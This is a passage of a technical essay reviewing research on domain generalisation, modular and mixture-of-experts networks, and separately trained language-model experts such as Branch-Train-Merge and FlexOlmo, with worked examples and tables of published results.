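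| Value of s in the new domain | All features | x alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

Dropping r would help only after the relation between r and y had lost half its strength. In the equation, however, r helps produce y, so changing s changes the mechanism that generates y. The simulation therefore shows the danger of relying on an unstable feature, whether or not that feature is a cause.

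Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) raise a more general objection in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training domain are also more accurate in the new one, which is called accuracy on the line. They argue that such benchmarks lack the kind of shift that makes unstable non-causal relations harmful, and so can't show the benefit of avoiding them. Colored MNIST does contain such a shift, since relying on colour helped in training and hurt in the test, but in Nastl and Hardt's tasks, adding features generally improved accuracy in both domains.

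This objection explains the result but doesn't overturn it. If researchers kept only benchmarks where higher accuracy in one domain means lower accuracy in the other, that choice would favor methods that avoid unstable features, but it wouldn't show how often such conflicts occur in practice. The sixteen tasks are some evidence that these conflicts are not typical, although the benchmark's makers chose the domains, so the tasks are not a random sample of real shifts. Nastl and Hardt argue that supporters of causal methods should now produce real datasets where these methods succeed.

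The paper itself mentions a possible example. Researchers had used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk of dying and could stay at home. Patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk, but only because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care. A model that relied on this correlation could lead doctors to keep them at home, without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

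An average over a whole domain can also hide failures of this kind. Suppose an extra feature raises accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent for nine-tenths of people and lowers it from 80 to 50 per cent for the rest. Overall accuracy still rises to 81.5 per cent. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for groups of examples where "accuracy on the line" breaks down, and found coherent ones. Because they searched for failures, their result shows that such groups exist, but not that anyone could have identified them in advance.

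### Larger tables

In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen objects to the assumption that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accurate predictions in use. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026) provides some evidence from eight large tables on subjects such as flight delays, weather and bank fraud. The researchers trained models on 10,000 to about ten million examples and tested them on both data like the training data and shifted data, usually from a later period.

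With smaller training sets, performance on familiar and shifted test data mostly improved together. From about a million examples, the two could diverge, and in several tasks more training data made neural networks better on familiar data but worse on shifted data. This happened when the researchers chose the settings using familiar data, as Nastl and Hardt had done. When they chose the settings using shifted data, performance after the shift generally held steady or improved. Boosted trees were less sensitive to which data was used.

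Rubachev and colleagues studied the amount of data and the choice of settings, not causal features, so their results don't change Nastl and Hardt's finding. But they show that accuracy on the line can fail on real tables as the training set grows. Several of Nastl and Hardt's datasets have between one and three million records, close to the size at which this failure began.

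## Neural modules trained together

None of the models in the tabular experiments had separate modules for separate mechanisms. One way to get them is to divide a neural network into modules, train them all on pooled data, and let training determine what each one does. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, argue for building in assumptions of this kind, because pooling more datasets is not by itself a reason to expect good predictions on a new distribution. But a network with separate modules doesn't necessarily learn separate mechanisms, and joint training links the modules in ways that separate training does not.

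### How one loss links the modules

In many modular networks, each module m produces an output y_m, a router gives it a weight p_m, and the prediction is the weighted sum

ŷ = p_1y_1 + … + p_My_M

If the loss is the squared difference between ŷ and the target y, a gradient step changes the parameters of module m in proportion to

p_m × (y − ŷ) × (slope of y_m with respect to those parameters)

The middle factor contains the outputs of all the modules. Suppose the target is 10, module 1 outputs 10, module 2 outputs 4, and both have weight 0.5. The prediction is 7, which is too low, so the training step raises both outputs, although module 1 was already correct. If module 1 had trained alone on this example, it would not have changed.

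The router links the modules in a second way. Routers usually compute a score for each module and use a softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to one. A gradient step then changes the score of module m in proportion to p_m(y − ŷ)(y_m − ŷ). In the example, module 1's score rises and module 2's falls, so module 2 will learn less from similar items in future. An early lead can therefore grow, as it did in the competition of experts.

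If a label sets the correct module's weight to 1 and all the others to 0, ŷ is that module's output. The other modules disappear from both formulas, so each module is trained separately.

### Recurrent modules that compete for input

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a state from each step to the next. In Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, the network consists of several small recurrent modules, each with its own state and parameters. Their motivating example is a pair of balls that move independently except when they collide. An ordinary recurrent network can represent k independent processes separately only if it sets a fraction (k − 1)/k of its connections to exactly zero, which is five-sixths of them for six processes. Gradient training is unlikely to find such a solution, so they build the separation in. Each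 step goes as follows:

1. Every module uses its current state to divide its attention between the input and a blank input of zeros.
2. The modules that pay least attention to the blank input become active. The experimenters fix the number of active modules in advance.
3. Each active module updates its state using its own parameters. The states of the others stay as they are.
4. The active modules read from the states of all the modules, again through attention, and add the result to their own.

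The modules are still trained together, with one loss and shared matrices that encode the input for the attention step. Gradients flow even through inactive modules. Goyal and colleagues say they use "mechanism" for both processes in the world and the modules that model them, so "independent" in the title describes both an aim and a design.

In the first test, the network received a short sequence of characters, then 50 blank steps, and then had to reproduce the characters. With 200 blank steps instead, its error (cross-entropy) was still 0.00. An LSTM (a standard recurrent network) with a state of the same size had an error of 3.56, and a transformer had an error of 0.54. This large advantage may simply come from modules staying inactive during the blank steps, which keeps their state unchanged however many there are.

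The second test was to recognise MNIST digits from their pixels, one at a time. The models trained on images of 14 by 14 pixels and then had to classify larger ones. These are the accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs:

| Model | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six modules, four active | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| Six modules, five active | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| Six modules, all active | 85.5 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
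| LSTM with a state of the same size | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
| Transformer | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

The network was far ahead on the larger images with four active modules, but with five it did worse than the LSTM at 19 by 19, and worse than the version with no competition. So the benefit depends heavily on the number of active modules, which someone has to choose, and it doesn't grow steadily with the amount of competition.

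Goyal and colleagues also trained models to predict videos of four bouncing balls and tested them on six to eight balls, and the other way round. The modular network predicted the motion better than an LSTM in both cases, and doubling the LSTM's size hardly changed the gap. The network as a whole therefore handled a change in the number of balls better, but this doesn't show that each module had learned the motion of one ball, since a module could have specialised in a region of the picture instead. The modules also depended on each other, since removing the communication between them made performance much worse in the copying and MNIST tasks.

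### Learned routing compared with correct routing

To find out whether modules match mechanisms, one has to know the mechanisms. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, therefore made artificial data from known rules. In the simplest task, a number c picks one of R rules at random, and the target is

y = α_c x_1 + β_c x_2

so each rule combines the two inputs with its own pair of weights. Other tasks used rules suited to recurrent networks or to attention. The models received both the inputs and c, and differed in how they used c:

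| Model | What decides which module is active |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing, because there is only one large network |
| Modular | A router that sees the inputs and c |
| Modular with restricted routing | A router that sees only c |
| Correct routing | The experimenters assign one module to each rule |

For the simplest task, correct routing is equivalent to training each module separately, using labels in a merged file to divide the data. The comparison therefore shows what happens when modules with the same architecture have to learn how to divide the task during training.

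Mittal and colleagues measured two ways in which this can go wrong. Collapse means that some modules are hardly used. One measure of it is 1 − R × (the share of the least-used module), which is 0 when all modules are used equally and 1 when one is never used. Poor specialisation means that modules don't stick to particular rules. One measure of this is

1 − I(module; rule) / log R

where I is the ordinary mutual information between the active module and the rule. Suppose that there are four rules and four modules, but one module handles two rules and another handles none. Collapse is then 1. The active module provides 1.5 bits of information about the rule, out of a possible 2, so the second measure is 0.25. If all four modules always contributed equally, collapse would be 0 but the second measure would be 1, the worst possible value. A network has to do well on both.

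The researchers trained about 20,000 models, with between 2 and 32 rules. Correct routing gave the best results in most comparisons, both on familiar data and on data with more widely spread inputs or longer sequences. Ordinary modular networks usually beat monolithic ones, but often only slightly. Their modules collapsed and specialised poorly, and both problems got worse as the number of rules grew. Correct routing also helped most when there were many rules. With only a few rules, monolithic networks did about as well and sometimes better.

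The modular networks could represent the correctly routed solution, but training did not find it. Restricting the router's input to c helped only a little, even though c specifies exactly which rule applies. A likely reason is that every module also receives c, so one module can learn several rules, and the loss does not penalize this. Keeping the labels is therefore not enough if nothing in training requires the modules to divide the rules according to them.

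These results come from unlimited artificial data and models that were not individually tuned, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. But the conclusion has held up in theory. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) likewise point out in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* that a modular design guarantees that modules can be combined but not that they specialise.

### Modules in a language model

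*Can Large Language Models Learn Independent Causal Mechanisms?* (Gendron, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses copies of LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 language model, as modules, each with its own small set of added weights. Only one of two specialised modules is active for each input, while a third, shared module processes every input. The router, another copy of the model, turns each text into a set of vectors, compares them with two cluster centres, and activates the specialised module assigned to the nearer centre. The centres are trained with a separate loss, so errors in the final answer do not affect the routing.

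The shared module still links the two specialised ones. Suppose a text activates the first specialised module. Its output affects the loss, which changes the shared module's weights. These weights affect the loss on the next text, which may train the second specialised module. Gendron and colleagues identify this path themselves and try to remove its effect with an extra term in the loss, the mutual information between the final internal states of the shared module, H_I, and those of a specialised one, H_S:

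I(H_I, H_S) = KL(P(H_I, H_S) ‖ P(H_I)P(H_S))

Here KL measures how far apart two distributions are. It is zero only if the two states are statistically independent. They argue that when KL reaches zero, the loss splits into independent parts and the modules no longer influence each other.

This doesn't follow. A final layer combines the two states into one prediction, so the error that trains one module still depends on the output of the other, as in the example with outputs of 10 and 4. Low dependence between activations is also weak evidence that the modules have learned independent mechanisms. Suppose each input contains two unrelated numbers, and two modules apply the same complicated function, one to the first number and one to the second. Their outputs are statistically independent even though the modules share a mechanism. Conversely, if two modules apply unrelated functions to the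 same number, their outputs will normally be dependent. The same distinction between variables and mechanisms applied to altitude and temperature.

The measurements also leave some doubt about whether the activations were independent. The estimated mutual information fell below 0.0001 during training, but the modules' states remained correlated, especially on test data. Independent states would be uncorrelated, so the estimate, computed on small batches of text, presumably misses some of the dependence. Gendron and colleagues attribute the correlation to general reasoning abilities that all the modules inherited from LLaMA2.

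They tested the system on two sets of puzzles. In ACRE, the model has to infer causes from a few examples, and in RAVEN it has to complete a sequence of figures. Each puzzle comes in ordinary language or in symbols, and each set has two test conditions that differ from training, such as unseen combinations of shape and colour. Averaging the published accuracies over the two formats and, where relevant, the two changed conditions gives these percentages:

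| Model | ACRE, as in training | ACRE, changed | RAVEN, as in training | RAVEN, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on both formats | 86.2 | 87.9 | 99.5 | 57.2 |
| Full modular system | 80.2 | 78.2 | 99.0 | 53.7 |
| Its shared module alone | 90.6 | 90.1 | 99.5 | 53.0 |
| Two models, one trained on each format | 99.9 | 99.8 | 97.1 | 40.0 |

Gendron and colleagues emphasise the four out of eight changed conditions in which their system beat the single model. On average it did worse than the single model in both sets. Its main weakness was ACRE in ordinary language, where it scored 65 per cent. The shared module alone scored 89 per cent and the matching specialised module 87, so the problem lay in how the system combined them. A different way of forming the clusters raised the score to 90 per cent. Each task had only one training run, so differences of a few points may be due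 to chance.

The last row, with figures from earlier work, is the closest to separate training, although the base model is shared. It has the best results on ACRE and the worst on changed RAVEN puzzles, so separation by format did not guarantee robustness. The learned router also separated texts only by format. On ACRE, it sent every text in ordinary language to one specialised module and every text in symbols to the other. Both formats describe the same puzzles, so this split does not correspond to two causal mechanisms.

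The modules gave some protection against forgetting. After further training on RAVEN, the system still solved 90 per cent of the symbolic ACRE puzzles, compared with 38 per cent for a single model trained in the same order. But its score on ACRE puzzles written in ordinary language fell from 65 to 9 per cent. Gendron and colleagues attribute this drop to continued changes in the step that combines the modules. Changes to a shared part can make a module useless even if the module's own weights stay the same.

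### Groups of experts that work on their own

Many large language models are now mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks and a router activates a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The experts seldom specialise in subjects. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) find that the experts in a standard mixture specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation, so a text about any subject uses most of them. For models that process pictures and text, *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) starts by noting that it was still unclear whether experts specialise at all.

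Wang and colleagues add one constraint. For each document, the router averages its weights over all the tokens to pick a pool of experts, and every token in the document must use experts from that pool. The pool size varies at random so that the model doesn't depend on one size. The documents don't need subject labels, because the constraint uses only the record of which tokens came from the same document, much as the causal de Finetti theorem uses the record of which patients shared a hospital.

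Their model has 128 experts, of which eight are active for each token, and trained on a trillion tokens. The researchers then kept only the experts most relevant to a subject, such as mathematics or biology, and deleted the rest:

| Share of experts kept | Loss of accuracy, standard mixture | Loss of accuracy, pools for each document |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | about 10 points | about 1 point |
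| 12.5 per cent | about 15 points | about 3 points |

With all its experts, the new model performed about as well as the standard one, though slightly worse on four of five groups of tests. Joint training can therefore produce groups of experts that work without the others, if the training method rewards this. Being able to work without the others is weaker than independence. All the experts learned from one loss, together with the layers they share, and deleting the biology experts doesn't test whether retraining them would harm the mathematics experts.

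### Noise and modular connections

In the experiments so far, the designers had divided the network into modules in advance. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, started with fully connected networks and asked when they become modular during training. The task had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a different nonlinear function of one input. A modular solution would use four separate sets of connections, but ordinary training produced networks that mixed the inputs in the early layers and separated them again later.

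The researchers then added random noise to the activity h of each unit during training, with a variance proportional to |h|^α. The connections remained mixed when α was 0, which made the noise the same size for every unit. Four separate modules appeared when α was 1 or 2, which gave more active units more noise.

Mixing increases error under this kind of noise because it relies on large signals that cancel. A network can produce the number 5 with one unit whose activity is 5, or by subtracting a unit at 100 from one at 105. If each unit's noise has a standard deviation of 10 per cent of its activity, the typical error is 0.5 in the first case and about 14.5 in the second.

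Qian and colleagues show that, in a network with one hidden layer, the noise raises the expected squared error by

σ² Σ_j (sum of squared outgoing weights of unit j) × |h_j|^α

where σ sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0, this is an ordinary penalty on large weights, which doesn't depend on whether the units mix the inputs. With α = 2, a unit is expensive if it is both very active and strongly connected to the next layer. The researchers added a version of this expression to the loss of deeper networks and got the same modules without any noise. The method works best with units whose output can grow without limit, and it failed in a linear network.

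In the finished modular network, no connection leads from one module's input to another module's output, and the total error is the sum of the four separate errors. Further training would therefore update each module from its own data only, even though there is a single loss. The links that joint training creates last only until the network has divided into separate modules.

This discovery takes a lot of data. To learn that an output depends on only one of the four inputs, the network needs examples that vary in every direction. If a single function takes m examples to learn, Qian and colleagues estimate that discovering D separate functions takes a number proportional to D × m^D. With m = 10, going from four functions to eight would multiply the data needed by 20,000. Someone who already knew which input belonged to which output could train all eight modules on roughly the data needed for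 one.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Qian and colleagues also tested whether networks built to be modular from the start can handle new combinations of inputs. They trained the networks on a bell-shaped function of two inputs. The inputs always had the same sign in training and opposite signs in the test, so training covered every value of each input but none of the test pairs.

One network processed each input in its own module and then combined the results. Its error was almost the same on the new pairs as on the familiar ones, and each module had learned the correct component, a quadratic function. A fully connected network of the same size did much worse on the new pairs. But in two or three out of 20 runs, the modular network found a different function that fitted the training data equally well and was wrong outside it. The test shows that knowing the right division beforehand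 is valuable, but not that modules which emerge through noise would bring the same benefit.

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that even when a task allows solutions made of reusable parts, gradient training finds them only in networks within a narrow range of depth and connectivity.

*Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (Willems, Sun and Schuller, 2026) uses pairs of objects as the new combinations. The network receives a picture and must determine whether one object is, for example, to the left of another. There are 36 objects, and the experimenters control how many different partners each one has during training. The fewer partners each object has, the more the network must rely on what it has learned about each object separately.

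SyncNet, a network by Willems and colleagues, assigns parts of the picture to separate modules. Each module has a changing direction, called its phase, and receives messages from the others in proportion to how closely their phases match its own. In the three hardest settings, SyncNet was more accurate on new pairs than any model they compared it with, by 5.1 percentage points in the hardest. But a version that chose messages by their content, with no phases, did equally well when trained from scratch. Willems and colleagues conclude that the advantage probably comes from dividing the network into modules rather than from the phases. Each module had also become tied to its part of the picture. Swapping the parts between modules without retraining hurt performance nearly as much as removing the selection of messages.

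## Language-model experts trained apart

Some developers of language models train a separate expert on each collection of text, such as news or program code, and then combine the experts. This is the closest large-scale practice to the separate training that Parascandolo and colleagues describe. The developers wanted cheaper training and control over data. They don't discuss causal mechanisms, so the comparison with independent mechanisms below is not their claim.

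### One expert for each source of text

In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) first train one model on mixed text, in what they call the seed phase. They then make eight copies and train each on text from a single source, such as court opinions. The copies exchange nothing during this training.

To predict the next token of a new text, the method takes a weighted average of the experts' predictions. The text has no source label, so the method in effect infers one by setting the weights with Bayes' rule. Each expert's weight is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave to the text so far. With two experts of equal prior weight, if the legal expert gave the text nine times the probability that the science expert did, their weights would be 0.9 and 0.1.

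The table gives perplexities for experts with 1.3 billion parameters each. A perplexity of 13 means that a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. All four methods had the same training budget.

| Method | Sources used in training | New sources |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on pooled text | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| Eight experts, pooled text divided at random | 17.4 | 20.4 |
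| Eight experts, one source each, no seed phase | 13.3 | 17.8 |
| Eight experts, one source each, with a seed phase | 13.0 | 16.3 |

The experts trained on random portions did worse than the single model, so having eight models does not explain the improvement. The data had to be divided by source. Li and colleagues suspect that experts trained on random portions make similar errors, in which case averaging the experts corrects little.

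Later work divided the text differently. *c-BTM* groups it by automatic clustering, and *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024) trains experts for different languages.

### When two models can be averaged

Running many experts takes a lot of compute, so Li and colleagues also tried averaging their parameters to get a single model. An average weighted towards the experts most relevant to each source had a perplexity of 13.4 on the training sources, better than the pooled model's 14.2. An equal average of all the experts had a perplexity of 18.0.

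Averaging the experts' weights depended heavily on the seed phase. In tests with smaller models, leaving it out gave perplexities in the thousands, even though the experts had all started from the same random weights. Experts trained without a seed phase still worked when their predictions were averaged instead. With 350 million parameters each, they reached a perplexity of 15.3 on the training sources, compared with 14.7 for experts that had a seed phase.

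One likely reason is that the hidden units of a network have no fixed order. Suppose a small network has two units. The first copies the input x_1 and has an outgoing weight of 4, and the second copies x_2 and has an outgoing weight of 2, so the output is 4x_1 + 2x_2. A second network with the two units swapped computes the same function. If we average the weights of the two networks, both units compute (x_1 + x_2)/2 and have an outgoing weight of 3, so the output becomes 3x_1 + 3x_2, even though both original networks computed 4x_1 + 2x_2. Training from a common, partly trained model makes it more likely that units in the same position keep matching roles.

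If averaging two models' weights works, this therefore suggests that the models still share much of their internal arrangement. That helps with merging, but it means the models are at most conditionally independent given their common starting point.

Averaging separately trained models can fail even when they all start from the same model. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) averaged models for mathematics, code, tool use and safety that had all branched from one model. The averaged model scored 36.9 out of 100 across seven groups of tests, compared with 31.3 for the original. When the separate training also included a long stage on specialised text, the averaged model scored only 6.5. Morrison and colleagues suggest that this stage moved the models too far apart.

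In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) average only part of each model. They train copies of Llama 2 separately on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They then keep the copies' feedforward networks, which process each token on its own, as separate experts in one model, and average the remaining layers, including the attention layers that pass information between tokens. Finally, they train the combined model on all the data for another 80 billion tokens.

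This model scored 47.9 on average, compared with 43.4 for combining the same experts' predictions and 44.5 for one ordinary model trained on the same data. But the last stage pools the data again, and its shared loss and router create links between the modules. In a shorter test, freezing the experts during this stage made almost no difference to the average score, so the joint training was apparently needed mainly for the router and the averaged layers.

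### How FlexOlmo trains experts without pooling their data

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, remove the joint stage. They have in mind hospitals, companies and other data owners who cannot hand over their text but could hand over an expert trained on it. The procedure is as follows:

1. The developers train a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text and give every data owner a copy.
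2. Each owner duplicates the feedforward networks. One copy, the public expert, stays fixed, as do the attention layers. The other copy becomes the owner's expert and trains on the owner's text for 50 billion tokens, always paired with the public expert.
3. The owner also makes a vector r_i, which the router will use to recognise suitable tokens. It starts as the average embedding (a numerical summary) of a sample of the owner's documents and is then trained along with the expert. The public expert's vector, r_pub, stays fixed.
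4. The owner hands over the expert and r_i. The developers put all the experts side by side and stack their vectors to form the router.

For a token with internal state x, the combined model gives expert i the score

r_i · x + b_i

where b_i is a negative number, and the public expert the score r_pub · x. In the full version, the four experts with the highest scores process the token, and the model weights their outputs by score.

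The fixed public vector, r_pub, makes scores from different owners comparable. Suppose that, for some token, the mathematics expert scores 1 point more than the public expert and the code expert scores 3 points more. If the public score is 2 in both training runs, the two experts score 3 and 5, and the code expert ranks higher. If the owners could change r_pub, the public score might be 6 in the mathematics run and 2 in the code run. The experts would then score 7 and 5, and the router would rank the mathematics expert higher even though it has the smaller advantage over the public expert.

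Each expert is trained without the other owners' experts, so this training gives the router no practice in choosing between them. The negative b_i partly compensates by requiring each expert to outscore the public one by some margin. An optional last step adjusts the router's vectors on public documents that a classifier identifies as similar to each owner's data.

### Comparison with pooled training

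Shi and colleagues simulated the private collections with data that they could obtain themselves. Their main comparison used public web text, mathematics, educational text and code. These are average scores over eight groups of tests:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| Best single expert (mathematics) | 42.5 |
| Equal average of all weights | 39.6 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, with its joint stage on public text only | 40.0 |
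| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo without the optional router step | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Pooled mixture of experts, same computation, half the data | 46.3 |
| Pooled mixture of experts, same data, twice the computation | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo did better than the other merging methods, though Branch-Train-MiX was at a disadvantage because its joint stage normally uses all the data. Training with the fixed public expert was essential, since the combined model scored only 38.8 without it.

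The comparison with pooling is less clear because neither pooled model matched FlexOlmo in both data and computation. FlexOlmo beat a pooled model trained with the same computation on half the data, but scored 3.7 points below one trained on all the data with twice the computation. In another test, Shi and colleagues added mathematics and code experts to a stronger public model. The resulting FlexOlmo model scored 52.8, while OLMo 2, an ordinary model trained further from the same checkpoint with equal computation, scored 49.8. But the FlexOlmo model needed 2.5 times as much computation to run.

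With all seven simulated private collections, FlexOlmo scored 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for Branch-Train-Merge. It scored higher than the news expert alone on news writing (80.7 against 77.7), but lower than the code expert on code (17.2 against 21.0) and the mathematics expert on mathematics (48.5 against 53.1). Training the experts separately preserves what each has learned, but the combined model doesn't always use all of it.

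### Adding, removing and replacing experts

The owner of a new collection trains an expert on it, and the developers add the expert and its vector to the model. Shi and colleagues extended the first version from four collections to eight in this way. The developers can remove a collection by deleting its expert and vector. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, performance on news writing fell, but performance on other tasks hardly changed.

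Without the optional router step, deletion removes everything the model learned from the collection, because no other part of the model depended on it. The router step adjusts all the vectors together, using documents chosen for their resemblance to the private data, so a small trace of the deleted collection may remain in the other vectors until someone repeats the adjustment.

Removing a collection also doesn't remove every fact in it, since the same facts may appear elsewhere. In Branch-Train-Merge, deleting the expert for a source raised perplexity on that source by an average of 11.9 when the seed phase had used only Wikipedia, but by 9.4 when it had used all eight sources, presumably because the seed model had retained some information from the deleted expert's source. Li and colleagues add that the effect of a deletion may depend on how much the sources overlap.

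Owners can contribute to FlexOlmo without sending their documents, but the weights they share may still reveal a few of those documents. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and counted how many continuations the models reproduced almost exactly in ten attempts. The public model reproduced 0.1 per cent, a mathematics model on its own reproduced 1.6 per cent, and FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert reproduced 0.7 per cent.

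*FlexMoRE* (2026) makes the experts smaller by storing most of them as low-rank corrections to the public expert. A rank-64 correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix is the product of a 4,096 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 4,096 matrix, so it needs about 520,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), the best version of FlexMoRE beat a comparable model with full-size experts while using less than a third of the parameters. Ai2, the institute behind FlexOlmo, took no part in the FlexMoRE research.

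Morrison and colleagues extend FlexOlmo to post-training, in which a model learns to follow instructions, call tools and refuse harmful requests. Freezing all the shared layers no longer works at this stage. A tool-use expert trained that way scored 20.3, close to the 19.6 of a model with no tool-use training, because it couldn't learn the new tokens that mark a tool call. Allowing the input and output layers to change raised its score to 46.4. For reinforcement learning, they let all the shared layers change. They then average the different versions of these layers and train the router on a small sample of data from every domain.

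The combined model scored 49.1. Retraining one model on all the new data scored 47.8 without the long stage on specialised text and 50.5 with it. The modular design was more clearly useful for updates. Replacing the code expert with a better one, while keeping the other experts fixed, had these effects:

| Version | Code | Mathematics | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old code expert | 33.4 | 56.6 | 45.9 | 94.3 |
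| New code expert | 49.9 | 56.2 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

This is good evidence that developers can improve one expert without much harm to the others. Other parts of the model are still affected, because the averaged layers and the router also depend on the new expert. The evidence doesn't extend to the public model, since replacing it currently means retraining every expert.

### What separately trained experts still share

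FlexOlmo satisfies the central requirement of separate training. Before the optional router step, no private text and no gradient passes from one owner's training run to another's. The public model is a common ancestor, however, so the derivation for the ten distortions applies only if we treat that model as known. Write B for the public model and everything else the training runs have in common. Then, for two experts E_1 and E_2 trained on D_1 and D_2,

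I(E_1:E_2|B*) ≤ I(D_1:D_2|B*) + constant

Given B, the experts share no more information than their datasets do. For the digits, we could also treat the main source of overlap, the distribution of clean images, as known, but there is no such simple description of everything two collections of text have in common.

The condition "given B" also leaves out much of what each private expert contains, because each one starts as an exact copy of the public expert and has about 4.3 billion parameters. *FlexMoRE*'s success suggests that what an expert adds to this copy can often be described much more briefly than the expert itself.

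The datasets overlap even though Shi and colleagues designed them to contain different documents. A classifier separated the news and creative writing from the public text, but all three came from the same web crawl. For the Reddit collection, GPT-4o mini rewrote posts as academic questions, so the expert learned partly from another language model's writing. Morrison and colleagues deliberately gave all their experts some of the same general examples. Without these, the mathematics expert lost many of its other abilities, so its average score at the instruction-training stage was 25.8 instead of 36.8.

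The experts' skills also overlap. Shi and colleagues trained a mathematics expert from a public model that scored 1.0 on code. That expert scored 18.1 on code, not far below the code expert's 22.4. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also found that training on mathematics raised the score on one programming test, from 12.8 to 25.0. Mathematical documents may contain programs, or the two subjects may require similar reasoning.

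### Sources of text are not causal mechanisms

Even if two collections had nothing in common given B, their experts would not necessarily correspond to two mechanisms. Li and colleagues define a domain by where its documents come from. A source label therefore identifies an environment in which several mechanisms operate, as a hospital's name does, rather than a single mechanism such as an image distortion. A news article, for example, depends on what happened, what the reporter knew, the newspaper's style and the grammar of the language, and one expert learns the combined result.

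Conversely, several experts may learn about the same mechanism. Suppose a programming language changes how it rounds numbers. The old rule appears in code, textbooks and forum posts, so retraining only the code expert could leave it in the education, Reddit and public experts. A sparse change in the world would therefore affect many parts of the model.

The tool-use expert comes closer to having a mechanism of its own. If a tool's developers changed the format of its commands, most of the retraining needed might be confined to that expert. Morrison and colleagues did replace an expert with a better one, but the tasks stayed the same and only the quality of the training changed. Neither their experiments nor those on FlexOlmo tested whether updating one expert is enough when one known mechanism changes.

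Li and colleagues tested their experts on eight new sources, including research papers on COVID-19. The experts predicted this unfamiliar text better than the pooled model, with a perplexity of 16.3 compared with 18.4. Without the seed phase, which first trains a common model on mixed text, their perplexity was 17.8. Most of the advantage on new sources therefore depended on that phase.
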